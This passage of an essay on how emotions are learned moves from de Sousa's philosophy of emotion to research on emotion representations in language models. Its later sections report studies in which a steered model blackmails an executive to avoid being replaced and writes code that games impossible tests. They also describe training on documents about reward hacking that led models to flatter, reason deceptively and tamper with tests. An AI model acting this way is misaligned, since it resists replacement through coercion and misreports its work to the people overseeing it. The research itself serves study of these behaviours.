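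Adam Morton, replying to de Sousa in the same symposium, prefers to speak of accuracy. He compares two made-up stories about London in 1887. In one, Sherlock Holmes gets out of a carriage in thick December fog. In the other, a boat drifts down the Baker Street canal in balmy winter weather. Neither story is true, but the first gets more of London right. Morton thinks emotions can be more or less accurate in a similar way. His idea suggests a way to check Ruth's disgust that doesn't depend on her upbringing. Her disgust comes with a story in which the gardener's mouth leaves something on a glass that her uncle's doesn't. That part of the story is false, and washing both glasses would reveal no difference. The check works less well on a story with few factual claims, such as the one behind the officer's belief that an unanswered insult stains a man.

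### Checking emotions against each other

For a wider standard, de Sousa proposes *axiological holism* ("axiological" means concerned with value). He holds that people cannot judge the value of each thing separately, by a single response to it, because all their emotions, and all the arguments they give about them, may bear on one another. Biology explains where a response came from but doesn't settle whether it suits life now, and social norms can be just as nasty as biological ones. If social norms were the final test, he points out, every social reformer would be wrong. The best anyone can do is compare all these considerations and adjust them until they agree, a state that philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*. De Sousa adds that people mostly weigh emotions in this process.

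Ruth has plenty of experiences to weigh against the lesson of the glass, all from the same culture as that lesson. The family's black cook kneads the bread with her bare hands, and Ruth eats it. A black nurse wiped her face and kissed her when she was small, and Ruth loved her. At church on Sundays, she hears about the Good Samaritan.

The writer Lillian Smith described a real conflict of this kind in *Killers of the Dream* (1949), her memoir of a Southern childhood. A girl called Janie came to live with Smith's family and shared her room. Then the adults learned that Janie was black and sent her away. When Smith asked why, her mother told her she was too young to understand. Smith grew up to be one of the best-known white opponents of segregation. But equilibrium doesn't guarantee that result, since Ruth could equally resolve her conflict by growing cold towards her old nurse.

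De Sousa considers a stronger objection, that agreement among emotions shows only that they are consistent. Perception has a better safeguard, because people can check one sense against another. Macbeth sees a dagger, reaches for it and finds nothing there. De Sousa asks what could check emotions as touch checks sight, and looks for an answer in the music of Milton Babbitt. Listeners may never hear the patterns in Babbitt's most difficult pieces, but a reader can find them in the score. De Sousa suggests that people might similarly use reasoning to discover that something has a value their emotions cannot yet register. For example, Ruth might conclude that the gardener is her equal while she still recoils from his glass.

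This helps, but Ruth's ways of reasoning also came from somewhere. In a society whose jokes, laws, sermons and table manners all present black people as unclean, and whose members never meet a black person who could surprise them, people's emotions could be in perfect equilibrium. De Sousa doesn't claim otherwise. He told Price that coherence shows only that a set of emotions could all be correct together, and that coherence is the best we can hope for with values.

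So holism avoids circularity when one scenario is bad, because a person's other responses can count against it. When a whole culture is bad, holism avoids circularity only if the culture's lessons conflict or its members react in ways that nobody taught them. Both are common. Disagreement played a similar role in the history of the kilogram. Over about a century, the official copies of the cylinder that defined the kilogram came to differ from it by around 50 millionths of a gram on average. The cylinder couldn't be wrong by definition, but the disagreement gave scientists a reason to distrust it, and in 2019 they replaced it with a definition based on a constant of nature. Critics of an emotion can use disagreement in the same way, but it is much less clear what they could use as a constant.

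De Sousa tests his view on Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who is helping Jim escape from slavery and believes this is theft. Huck writes a letter to betray Jim. Then he remembers Jim standing watch to let him sleep, and he tears up the letter, expecting to go to hell for it. De Sousa thinks Huck's emotion is true and his principles are false. The philosopher Alison McIntyre argues that Huck isn't irrational, because his action agrees with what he really values and conflicts only with what he wrongly believes he values.

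The example works partly because readers already know that slavery is wrong. If Ruth grew up to believe in equality, her disgust might also resist her principles, and in that case the principles would be right. A conflict between feeling and principle is a sign that something needs revision, but it doesn't show what.

### Outlaw emotions

Criticism may also come from people whom a culture's scenarios serve badly. In "Love and Knowledge" (1989), the philosopher Alison Jaggar discusses *outlaw emotions*, which conflict with the feelings a society expects. When someone tells a racist joke, the expected response is amusement, but black listeners are more likely to be angry. A woman whose boss makes sexual remarks may feel uncomfortable or afraid when others expect her to be flattered. Someone who has such a feeling alone may think she is insane. When several people discover that they share it,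 they can start to ask what is wrong with the situation.

If emotions come from learned scenarios, emotions that go against what a culture teaches need explaining too, and the roles in a scenario may explain them. Most people learn the scenario for joking as the teller or as part of the laughing audience. The person the joke is about has also learned what it is like to be insulted in public, perhaps in the school playground, and she recognises that scene when others see only a joke. On this reading, she can criticise her culture from within, by applying one of its scenarios where she was taught to apply another.

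Disapproval from others does not make an emotion correct. A man who resents having to share a lunch counter with black customers may also find his feelings unwelcome. Jaggar therefore proposes that appropriate emotions are those characteristic of a society in which everyone thrives, or those that help to bring such a society about. This is an attractive standard for deciding which emotions to encourage, but using it to test whether an emotion fits its object seems to commit the moralistic fallacy, because an emotion might help to create a better society and still misrepresent what it is about. For example, a campaigner might be useful because he is angrier at a minor official than the official deserves. Jaggar makes a more secure point about evidence, which is that people in the worse-off role notice things that nobody in the better-off role has any reason to look for.

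### Why emotions outlast judgements

Suppose Ruth does change her mind. At forty-five she thinks segregation was evil, but she still hesitates before drinking from a glass a black colleague has just used. Philosophers call an emotion that persists against a person's own judgment *recalcitrant*. In the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, de Sousa warns that when feelings seem out of place, people tend to invent explanations for them, usually explanations that others will accept. Ruth may tell herself, for example, that she hesitates because the glass is chipped. Majeed suggests that some recalcitrant emotions rest on a deeper conviction, perhaps an unconscious one. If Ruth's emotion does, she has changed her mind less completely than she thinks.

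It is odd that we call people irrational for recalcitrant emotions, which conflict with their own judgement. As the philosopher Bennett Helm pointed out, nobody is called irrational for seeing a straight stick as bent in water while knowing that it is straight. Michael Brady argued that a recalcitrant emotion is irrational because it wastes attention on something the person has already decided doesn't need it. Tappolet (2016) replies in *Emotion and Perception* that this explains fear better than other emotions. Disgust and boredom can also be recalcitrant, but disgust often makes people look away and boredom lets their attention drift.

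Tappolet's own answer is that people can retrain their emotions but not their vision. Ruth can't stop the hesitation as it happens, but therapy or a different environment could weaken it over the years, so it makes sense to ask her to try. Tappolet relies on the principle that people are only obliged to do what they can. This explains well why others can blame Ruth for doing nothing about her disgust, but it explains less convincingly why the disgust itself is irrational. A person whose phobia resisted every treatment would no longer be at fault, but her fear would conflict with her beliefs as much as before.

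Tappolet's account also requires that emotions resist reasoning in the moment but can change over time. Majeed, in *The “Puzzle” of Emotional Plasticity*, objects that de Sousa's 1987 book assumes this combination without explaining it. He finds an explanation in the work of the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who thought that infants are born ready to learn certain kinds of things but without finished modules. Repetition makes some responses automatic and hard to influence by thinking, and this can happen at any age. On this account, Ruth hesitates before she has any thought because she practised hesitating for years.

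Karmiloff-Smith explained flexibility with a second process. Once someone has mastered a skill, her mind recodes the knowledge implicit in it into a simpler, more general form that she can use elsewhere. A beginner at the piano can play a piece faster or slower but can change little else about it. When she knows the piece well, she can start in the middle, change the arrangement and eventually improvise.

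Majeed applies this to jealousy. A jealous man learns, with difficulty, to see his partner's flirting with one colleague as harmless. With practice he can do the same when she flirts with other people, then when she gives more attention to their children than to him, and later when friends seem to neglect him. Gradually he becomes a less jealous person. If he still can't do this in one situation, he can practise on easier ones and hope that the skill carries over, although Majeed calls this part "fairly speculative".

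A critic might say that the man is as jealous as ever and has only become good at managing his jealousy. Majeed answers that psychologists normally count successful regulation as a change in the emotion, but this is mostly a point about how people use a word. He also cites evidence that regulation lowers activity in the brain regions that generate emotions. This is a better answer, but lower activity while someone is trying to stay calm doesn't show that the tendency to be jealous has gone.

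On Karmiloff-Smith's account, the old automatic response stays intact, and the new knowledge acts on its output. Research on fear in animals also suggests that new learning does not erase the old. The psychologist Mark Bouton reviewed experiments in which rats learned in one box that a tone meant a shock, then heard the tone without shocks in a second box until they stopped freezing. Many froze again when they were returned to the first box. If scenarios work the same way, Ruth may drink without hesitating for years and then recoil in her mother's kitchen.

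### Learning another pattern

If an old scenario is hard to erase, a person probably needs another to put beside it. De Sousa observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that it is easier to think of something than to avoid thinking of it, so telling Ruth not to think about the gardener's mouth will fail. She will have something else to notice if she sees the glass as one that a tired man drank from on a hot day, as her father might. This is an example of what de Sousa calls re-gestalting, and it depends on her having the other scene ready.

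The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has explained how literature supplies such scenes. In *Poetic Justice* (1995) she discusses Richard Wright's novel *Native Son*, about Bigger Thomas, a young black man in Chicago who kills a white woman. Nussbaum argues that readers come to see how far racism has shaped his fear, shame and violence. In the opening scene, Bigger's mother and sister scream at a rat in the single room where the family lives, and he kills it with a frying pan. Ruth, whose mother taught her to feel disgust towards black people, would share a black family's disgust at the rat when she read this scene.

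Jenefer Robinson, whom Majeed discusses in his tribute to de Sousa, says a novel can educate emotions in two ways. It can show how a character's feelings change what she notices, and it can have a similar effect on readers by changing how they see the characters as they read. Both are plausible, though the measured effects of reading fiction are small. Novels can also reinforce harmful scenarios. For example, Thomas Dixon's *The Clansman* (1905) made heroes of the Ku Klux Klan.

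Argument can help too, especially when a scenario rests on a belief that people rarely state. De Sousa has written a chapter on whether people can talk themselves out of jealousy. He has long doubted the norm of sexual exclusiveness behind it, and he told Price that he had tried to find plausible arguments for that norm in his 1987 book and failed. He calls it *ideology* when people take an arbitrary norm for a consequence of nature, as in the claim that humans are a monogamous species. Much adult jealousy seems to involve another such idea, that affection given to one person must be taken from another. This was roughly true for Nora at two and a half, since her mother had only one lap. It is much less obviously true of her husband's friendship with Anna. Some people in open relationships report pleasure at a partner's happiness with someone else, which they call *compersion*. This suggests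 that the normal response to a rival can vary more than most people assume, though people who choose such relationships may have been less jealous to begin with.

Nora might accept all this and still notice the phone face down on the table. If Majeed is right, she would have to practice the new interpretation on many such evenings, starting with the ones that bother her least, before it came to her as quickly as the old one.

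## What language models learn from stories about emotion

If Nora can change her jealousy only by practising on many evenings, she probably hasn't stored it as rules that she could look up and edit. In 1987, de Sousa applied a similar thought to computers in a guess about connectionist systems, which learn from examples. In the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he said he had made the guess "from the sidelines", and he thought nothing had come of it.

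Conventional programs contained only what their programmers had thought of. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, for example, built Parry, a program that simulated a paranoid patient and fooled some psychiatrists. Parry had modules for perception, belief and desire, and settings that regulated or disrupted them. Colby had to work out beforehand what a paranoid person finds suspicious.

Language models are connectionist systems that developers train to predict the next word of a text. Nobody writes in their knowledge of suspicion by hand, and whatever they learn about emotion is a by-product of that training.

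### Predicting the next word

Suppose the training text contains this short story. Marta reads a list of thanks twice, and her name is missing. When the manager asks if she is staying for cake, she says she is *busy*. Before the network receives the last word, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The numbers below are invented.

| Next word | Probability early in training | Probability after many stories about people being left out |
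|---|---|---|
| busy | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| tired | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| happy | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| any other word | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The *loss* measures how badly the network did. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that came next. A probability of 0.02 for "busy" gives a loss of 3.91, and a probability of 0.20 gives 1.61. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly changes the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its predictions, in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

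If Marta had said she was happy to stay, the later network would have done worse than the early one, with a loss of 4.61 instead of 2.53. The change in the table therefore helps only if people in stories who find their names missing usually react roughly as Marta does. Over billions of words, the network's predictions come to reflect how people usually react in a given type of situation. This is close to what de Sousa calls a normal response, but it is what is normal for people in texts, who may react more dramatically than people in real offices.

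The story never mentions hurt or anger. A model can predict "busy" more easily if it connects Marta's answer with the name missing from the list and with her reading the list twice, as people do when they expected to find something there. Current language models have a mechanism called *attention*, which calculates how much each earlier word should contribute to the next prediction. If the missing name contributes more than the cake, the network has something that works a little like salience. The resemblance is limited because the weighting serves to predict a word, and the details that help with this may not be the ones an offended person would dwell on.

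A network could also lower its loss more crudely, by learning only that people who decline invitations often say they are busy, without detecting the slight. Researchers can test which of these a network has learned by changing the situation while keeping the wording almost the same.

### From predictor to assistant

A network trained only to predict text will continue whatever it is given. If a user types a question, it may produce more questions, because questions often come in lists. Developers therefore train it further, typically on examples of good answers at first. They then have people or other models score its answers before adjusting its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This second stage is called *post-training*, and the first, next-word prediction, is called *pretraining*.

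Post-training produces a fairly stable character, the assistant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compare the network to a novelist and the assistant to one of the novel's characters. They argue that because developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, the network fills the gaps with what it learned in pretraining about how people behave. On this view, an assistant's sympathy for a user whose dog has died draws on the many sympathetic people in the training text.

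### Tests of emotional understanding

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five tests that psychologists use to measure how well people understand emotions. ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each took every test ten times, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when psychologists first validated them.

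| Test | What it asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Which emotion a situation causes, or what caused an emotion | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Which two emotions a person in a longer description is feeling | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | What somebody in an unpleasant situation should do | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | What to think when something at work upsets you | 86% | 56% |
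| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | What to do about an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

In one item from the first test, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to choose between joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. Such items test knowledge of situation types quite directly. A few items instead give the emotion, and the test-taker has to identify its likely cause.

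The last three tests are about responses, but the correct answer is the best response, whereas a scenario contains the normal one. When a boss complains about neglected work, many people conclude that he is always unfair and think about resigning. That is a wrong answer on the regulation test. A model with a high score has learned what a sensible counsellor would recommend, which is only part of what people learn about anger.

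The models might have seen the questions during training. The full item lists for the first three tests are publicly available, while the regulation test's items are copyrighted. If memorised answers explained the scores, the models' lead over people should be greatest on the public tests. It was 18 points on two of them and 26 on the third, but 30 on the regulation test. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because copyrighted material also ends up in training data.

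The scoring probably helped the models too. The test designers took many of the correct answers from psychological theories, which presumably appeared in textbooks in the models' training data. Many of the people in the comparison group were undergraduates.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new items, which is harder to do from memory. Human raters judged that 88% of its 105 new scenarios were not very similar to any original one. When 467 people took both versions, they got 62% right on the original tests and 63% on the new ones. Differences on individual tests could be large, as people scored 93% on the new version of the emotion management test and 69% on a short form of the original. People also sorted the new scenarios into slightly fewer groups than the originals, 6.4 on average compared with 6.9. So ChatGPT-4 could invent recognisable emotional situations, though perhaps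 a slightly narrower range of them.

None of this tests salience. Alfonso's story is a single sentence, and its writer had already left out irrelevant details such as the weather and the rest of the staff. Priya had to notice the missing name at her meeting for herself, but a model can choose "relief" for Alfonso without having to find the relevant fact among thousands of others.

### Emotion representations

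Multiple-choice answers don't show how a model produces them. As the model processes each word, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to fear or joy.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the most capable models. They used 171 emotion words, including "jealous", "ashamed" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories, twelve on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through the characters' situation and what they did, said and thought. In one topic, a person discovers that their partner has been taking secret phone calls.

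For each emotion, the researchers averaged the network's activations over all the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral conversations, to reduce unrelated influences. The resulting direction is called the emotion representation.

The method resembles the way de Sousa thinks people learn an emotion, because it extracts what many scenes with the same emotion have in common. But it finds representations the network already had and doesn't show when or from which texts the network acquired them. *Emotions Where Art Thou*, discussed below, suggests studying how these representations develop during pretraining, which would require saved copies of a large model from different stages of training.

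The representations also became active when nobody named an emotion. A user whose colleague had taken credit for her work activated "angry", and one with an eviction notice and no savings activated "desperate". In the most useful test, a user says that she feels great, has taken some Tylenol and would like help getting more. The researchers kept her cheerful message the same and changed only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a potentially fatal 8,000. The change made no systematic difference in the network's early layers, but in later layers the representation of "terrified" was stronger for the larger dose.

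Nearly every word in the two messages is the same, so the network can't be relying on gloomy vocabulary. It has to combine the number with the drug's name, and the result corresponds to danger, the formal object of fear. De Sousa's account also requires fear to follow the facts about what is dangerous, so the result can be relevant to emotion even though it draws on medical knowledge.

The representations are arranged much as human ratings of emotions are. They vary most along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant, and next most along one that runs roughly from calm to excited. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in an earlier human study, the first direction correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness, and the second at 0.66 with their ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a much simpler program might find the same arrangement in the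 emotion words alone.

Their results about roles are more informative. In dialogues, the network has one representation for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. Neither is specific to the assistant or the user, and the researchers found the same pattern when they called the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". The representation of the other party's emotion also seems to include how the current speaker might react. These representations appear to be like the roles in a jealousy scenario, which different people can fill. Human learners, however, usually start from their own role.

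### Changing the representations

A network can contain a representation of an emotion without using it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers add the direction for that emotion to the activations while the model is running, or subtract it, and see what changes. They call this *steering*.

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it acts as Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. They used an early version of the model because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Steering it moderately towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and with the same amount of steering towards "calm" it never blackmailed him or her.

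They also gave the model seven programming tasks in which no legitimate program could pass all the tests. The model could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that worked only on the test cases. Cheating rose from about 5% when they strongly subtracted "desperate" to about 70% when they strongly added it.

The transcripts from one of these tasks show something like a shift in salience. The model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. In an unsteered run, it measured how slow its program was, tried alternatives, and concluded that the time limit was probably too strict. In a run with "desperate" added, it went back to the test cases and found that most of the lists were evenly spaced, so a formula could give the total without adding up the numbers. It wrote a program that checked only ten numbers and treated the rest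 as following the same pattern. The evenly spaced lists were there in both runs, just as Othello had known all along that Desdemona deceived her father. This compares only two transcripts, and the model also cheated on this task in 30% of unsteered runs, but it cheated in every run with "desperate" added.

The change in conduct didn't depend on the model's writing desperate sentences. Adding "desperate" directly raises the probability of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", but the cheating run contained no visible sign of desperation. Unpleasantness alone doesn't explain the change either, since adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but adding a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat.

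Independent studies have found similar representations in other models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested nine small models, from GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to versions of Llama with three billion. Steering moved all of them in the expected direction, including those with no post-training. The changes ranged from +17 to +7,591, but their sizes can't be compared between models because they depend largely on how each network's activations are spread out. These are also changes in activation, which are weaker evidence than changes in behavior.

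*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three raters, who didn't know which texts had been steered towards joy or anger, unanimously recognized the intended tone. The texts steered towards joy were fluent, but the angry ones degenerated into garbled swearing. Steering may put a network in a state that no ordinary text would produce, so its behavior may not reliably show what the representations normally do.

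*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that emotion representations point in consistent directions across datasets and languages if the training text contains enough of the relevant language and style. Steering shifted the emotion about 50% on average in Hindi, the weakest result, and more than 80% in German theatre texts. This fits the view that the networks learn the representations from human writing.

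### Emotion or situation

These directions may represent the situations that usually go with emotions rather than the emotions themselves. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method used on Claude can't distinguish the two. The "desperate" direction, for example, might represent having little time and no good options. Steering would still work, because the emotion and the situation occur together so often, but it would miss other features of the situation that matter but don't correspond to any emotion.

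The design of the stories partly addresses this objection. The model generated stories for every emotion on every topic, including "calm" stories about the partner's secret phone calls and "jealous" stories about a neighbour's fence. Averaging over 100 topics should therefore remove much of what is specific to any one topic. It can't remove everything, because a story about a calm person with a secretive partner needs a reason for the calm, perhaps a surprise party, so the situation changes with the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that details of the settings may have affected their results.

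De Sousa's account would not be much weakened if the directions turned out to represent situations, since a scenario consists of a situation type and a response. It matters more whether the network has joined the two. The steering experiments suggest that it has, since adding the direction changed what the model did. But a network could also get from "little time, no options" to blackmail by reasoning about what works, and a defender of the situational explanation could say that steering only changed the facts the model reasoned from.

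### What post-training changes

The assistant's emotional habits could come from pretraining, on stories and other text, or from post-training. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the base model Anthropic made it from, looking at activations just before the assistant begins its reply. The two models' activations were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Post-training had made representations such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active and ones such as "playful", "spiteful" and "enthusiastic" less active. These changes were much the same for both kinds of question.

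One of the difficult prompts comes from a user who has stopped talking to most people because, she says, only the AI understands her. Her family disapproves. The situation has all three roles in a drama of jealousy, since the assistant relies, or could rely, on her attention, and her family are its rivals. Before post-training, the representation of "jealous" was more active on this prompt, and the model called her trust an honour before mentioning her isolation. After post-training, the representations of "weary" and "gloomy" were more active instead, and the model began by expressing concern for her. This is only one prompt, and the researchers don't interpret it this way. But it shows how training can leave a situation type in place and change the response, as when Nora's father picks her up and gives her something to do other than pinch her brother.

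This comparison used representations found in the finished model to measure both networks, assuming that those representations mean the same thing in the base network. If post-training had shifted their directions, the comparison could have missed it. The small models with no post-training are further evidence that prediction alone can produce such representations.

### After a distressing story

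Schlegel and colleagues suggest that language models have an advantage over people because moods and tiredness don't affect how well they apply what they know about emotions. Other experiments cast some doubt on this. In *Assessing and Alleviating State Anxiety in Large Language Models*, Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80, and it scored about 31. After it processed a first-person account of a traumatic event, such as a military ambush or a serious accident, its average score was about 68, which would count as high anxiety in a person. When relaxation exercises followed the account, the score fell to about 44.

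This is easy to explain without supposing that GPT-4 has any state like anxiety. The questionnaire asks how much one agrees with statements such as "I feel calm", and people who have just described an ambush seldom agree. A network trained to continue text should therefore predict an anxious person's answers after such a story. If so, GPT-4 has learned a type of situation and a typical response to it, but the response is only the way people fill in questionnaires.

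Measuring something other than questionnaire answers helps. Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023) found that prompts designed to make GPT-3.5 anxious also made its answers more biased on tests of prejudice, though nobody had told it that anxious people were supposed to be more prejudiced. Later work has found related effects in newer models. Soligo and colleagues, cited by Sofroniew and colleagues, studied expressions of distress in Google's Gemma and Gemini models and proposed further training to reduce them.

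Sofroniew and colleagues studied how earlier text affects Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of emotion, without asking the model how it felt. In two versions of a prompt, a user says her marriage has been going well or badly lately, then asks for advice about an anniversary party in exactly the same words. In the late layers, the difference between the versions persisted through the identical request. Just before the reply began, the representation of "happy" was much more active for the couple who were doing well. A human listener would also hear the party plans differently after learning that the marriage was in trouble.

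The representations also changed as the model worked on its own tasks. During one impossible programming task, the "desperate" representation became more active with each failed test and less active when a dishonest solution passed. In a long programming session, it became more active when the model wrote in its reasoning how much of its text allowance it had used.

A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas Claude's representations of emotion mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to predicting the next few words. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to one character but found no convincing evidence of one. They trained a detector on conversations in which a character's emotion was hidden or unexpressed, and it did well on similar conversations. On ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little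 emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of its training examples. The network can look back at earlier text, so it may not need to maintain a lasting emotional state.

### Training on stories about characters

All of these experiments examine a network after training. To find out what stories teach, researchers have to vary the stories, as Tsai and colleagues did when they read preschoolers either an exciting or a calm book. With a language model, researchers can vary a much larger share of what the learner reads and then measure its behavior.

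In *Taken Out of Context*, Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on descriptions of made-up chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, answers questions in German. The training text described Pangolin but contained no conversations with it. When the researchers later had the model answer as Pangolin, it often replied in German, but only if the training text had included many rewordings of the same description.

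In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Nathan Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a habit tied more closely to particular situations than speaking German is. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating, as in the programming tasks. They generated two sets of documents, one in which Claude tends to cheat this way and another in which it never does. Neither set included examples of cheating that a model could copy. Models trained on the first set flattered users more and reasoned more deceptively, and in rare cases they tampered with the tests meant to check their code. Training on the second set made no difference or reduced such behavior. Further training of the kind developers give commercial models removed the worst effects, but some subtler ones remained.

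In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on text collections that contained different amounts of writing about AI systems. Adding documents in which AI systems behave badly made the models behave worse on the researchers' tests. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well reduced the rate of bad behavior from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

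These are the only experiments described here in which researchers controlled what the models read, and they show that descriptions of how a character behaves can change how a model behaves. It is less certain what the models learned. They may have learned a general fact, such as "AI systems cheat", and applied it to the character they were playing. That would be more like learning from the warning about the cuscus than like learning what a slight is. Because the documents were about AI systems, the results are weak evidence about whether a thousand stories about people who were left off lists would change what a model picks out when somebody's name is missing.

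Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers could choose pretraining text with more examples of people who handle emotions well, and could include stories in which AI characters do too. An experiment to test this could train two otherwise identical models, one on stories in which people who are left out withdraw and one on stories in which they ask why. Both models would then get a long, ordinary record of a meeting, with one name missing from the thanks and no hint that the omission mattered. The experimenters would compare whether each model mentioned the omission, what questions it asked and what it advised the person to do.

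## Whether a model acquires the scenario or only a description of it

Suppose researchers ran that experiment, and the model trained on stories of withdrawal treated the missing name differently from the model trained on stories of asking. A sceptic could still say that both models had learned only a description of being left out, just as someone can learn from travel guides what people eat in Lisbon without eating there. To answer the sceptic, we have to say what acquiring a scenario requires beyond knowing what it contains.

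### Five conditions

De Sousa wrote about people, but his account implies five conditions we can apply to any learner. Nora's jealousy meets all five, while someone who knew jealousy only from reading would meet some.

| Condition | Nora | Someone who has only read about jealousy |
|---|---|---|
| A situation type | She recognises scenes in which affection she relies on goes to somebody else. | Can say which situations make people jealous. |
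| A normal response | She clings, asks questions or goes quiet. | Can say what jealous people do. |
| An early response that others name | She pinched Tom's foot, and then her father said "jealous". | Met the word first. |
| Unprompted control of attention and inference | The phone lying face down stands out, and "fine" sounds evasive. | Agrees that the phone is suspicious when somebody asks. |
| A fixed formal object | Her jealousy ascribes a threat to that affection, so it is mistaken if there is no threat. | Uses the word correctly, but has no jealousy that could be mistaken. |

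Theorists disagree about which components of an emotion are essential, a dispute that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "problem of parts". For de Sousa, control of attention must be among the most important, since he thinks emotions contribute to thinking by controlling attention. A learner with a strange childhood might be a borderline case, but one to whom nothing ever stood out would lack most of what his theory describes.

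Language models do well on situation types. They pick the right emotion for Alfonso when his supervisor leaves, and Claude's representation of terror grows stronger as the dose of Tylenol rises. Their record on normal responses is more mixed. Models can write what a jealous person would say, and steering an emotion representation changes both what a model does and how it sounds. But *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports that models often fall back on standard emotional templates instead of adjusting to the particular feelings in a dialogue. A child who gave every unhappy friend the same pat on the back would have learned how to respond to someone upset, but not yet how to respond to grief or shame in particular. Some responses are also impossible for a chatbot, which can't blush and can't really go quiet, because it answers every message.

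No model meets the condition about an early response. Before training, a network gives every word roughly the same probability, so it has no response that corresponds to the pinch. Post-training is a little more like Nora's evening at the armchair, because the model does something, people react, and its weights change. But raters score an answer without saying what the model was feeling, and by then the model has already processed the word "jealous" in many stories.

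The remaining two conditions, the control of attention and the formal object, are where the disagreement lies.

### The case that a model gets the scenario

A paradigm scenario is a type, which is why Nora and Joseph's brothers can share one. On de Sousa's account, culture passes these types on through stories. If people can acquire a scenario from a book, it isn't obvious why a network trained on the books couldn't acquire it too, much as a tune is the same whether someone plays it or whistles it.

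Children learn jealousy at home, and stories then reinforce and refine it. That order is less clear for emotions that people learn mostly from talk and reading. An army officer of the 1820s had been angry as a small child, but he learned later, from novels, regimental gossip and the example of other officers, that an insult at cards wounded his honour and called for a duel. Elaborate romantic love may be similar, if La Rochefoucauld was right that some people would never have fallen in love if they had never heard of it.

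De Sousa also thinks that adults interpret their own emotions partly through scripts. He told Price that people ascribe emotions even to themselves "in the light of half conscious assumptions about how we are supposed to respond". A man who says he is heartbroken may be reporting, in part, what a man in his position ought to feel. If so, a model whose emotional language comes from scripts differs from him in degree. A sceptic could instead conclude that the man isn't entirely heartbroken, which also seems right.

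Prediction provides a better argument, because a model can't predict what a jealous character will say next from a list of facts about jealousy. When Othello questions Emilia, for example, a model has to give weight to the time Cassio and Desdemona spend together to predict that he will ask whether they ever whispered. To predict that he will discount Emilia's answer, it has to give her honesty less weight than an impartial listener would. The details that matter change with each scene and character, so a rule like "jealous men are suspicious" won't pick them out. The model has to work out what is relevant to Othello, which is a version of the frame problem. If it does this well, the details a jealous man would seize on shape its output, at least while it is writing Othello's lines.

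### The case that it gets only a description

Only her mother's attention ended Nora's distress when she first responded this way, which showed what the distress was about. Her father then gave a name to a response that already had an object, whereas a model learns to connect the word "jealous" to other words. The closest parallel to Nora's response occurs when a model works on a task of its own. Claude's "desperate" representation rose with each failed test and fell when a dishonest solution passed, so an outcome ended it, as her mother's attention ended Nora's distress. But Claude had acquired the representation from text long before it had any tasks.

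A second argument is that the model has nothing to lose. De Sousa's 1987 book started from the idea that emotions play such a large part in our lives that they must have some biological function. Nora needed her mother, but an assistant loses nothing when a user closes the window and goes to dinner with her family. A model working on a task does have an aim, and failure affects what it does next, but the aim came from the user's request and ends with the conversation.

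This is a serious difficulty for jealousy, but less of one for emotions that people feel on someone else's behalf. When Priya shows a friend the minutes of her meeting, Priya is the one with something at stake, but a good friend still notices that the thanks leave her out and is indignant for her. So when Priya shows the minutes to an assistant, the question is whether it has the scenario for seeing a friend slighted, which requires much less of it than the scenario for being slighted.

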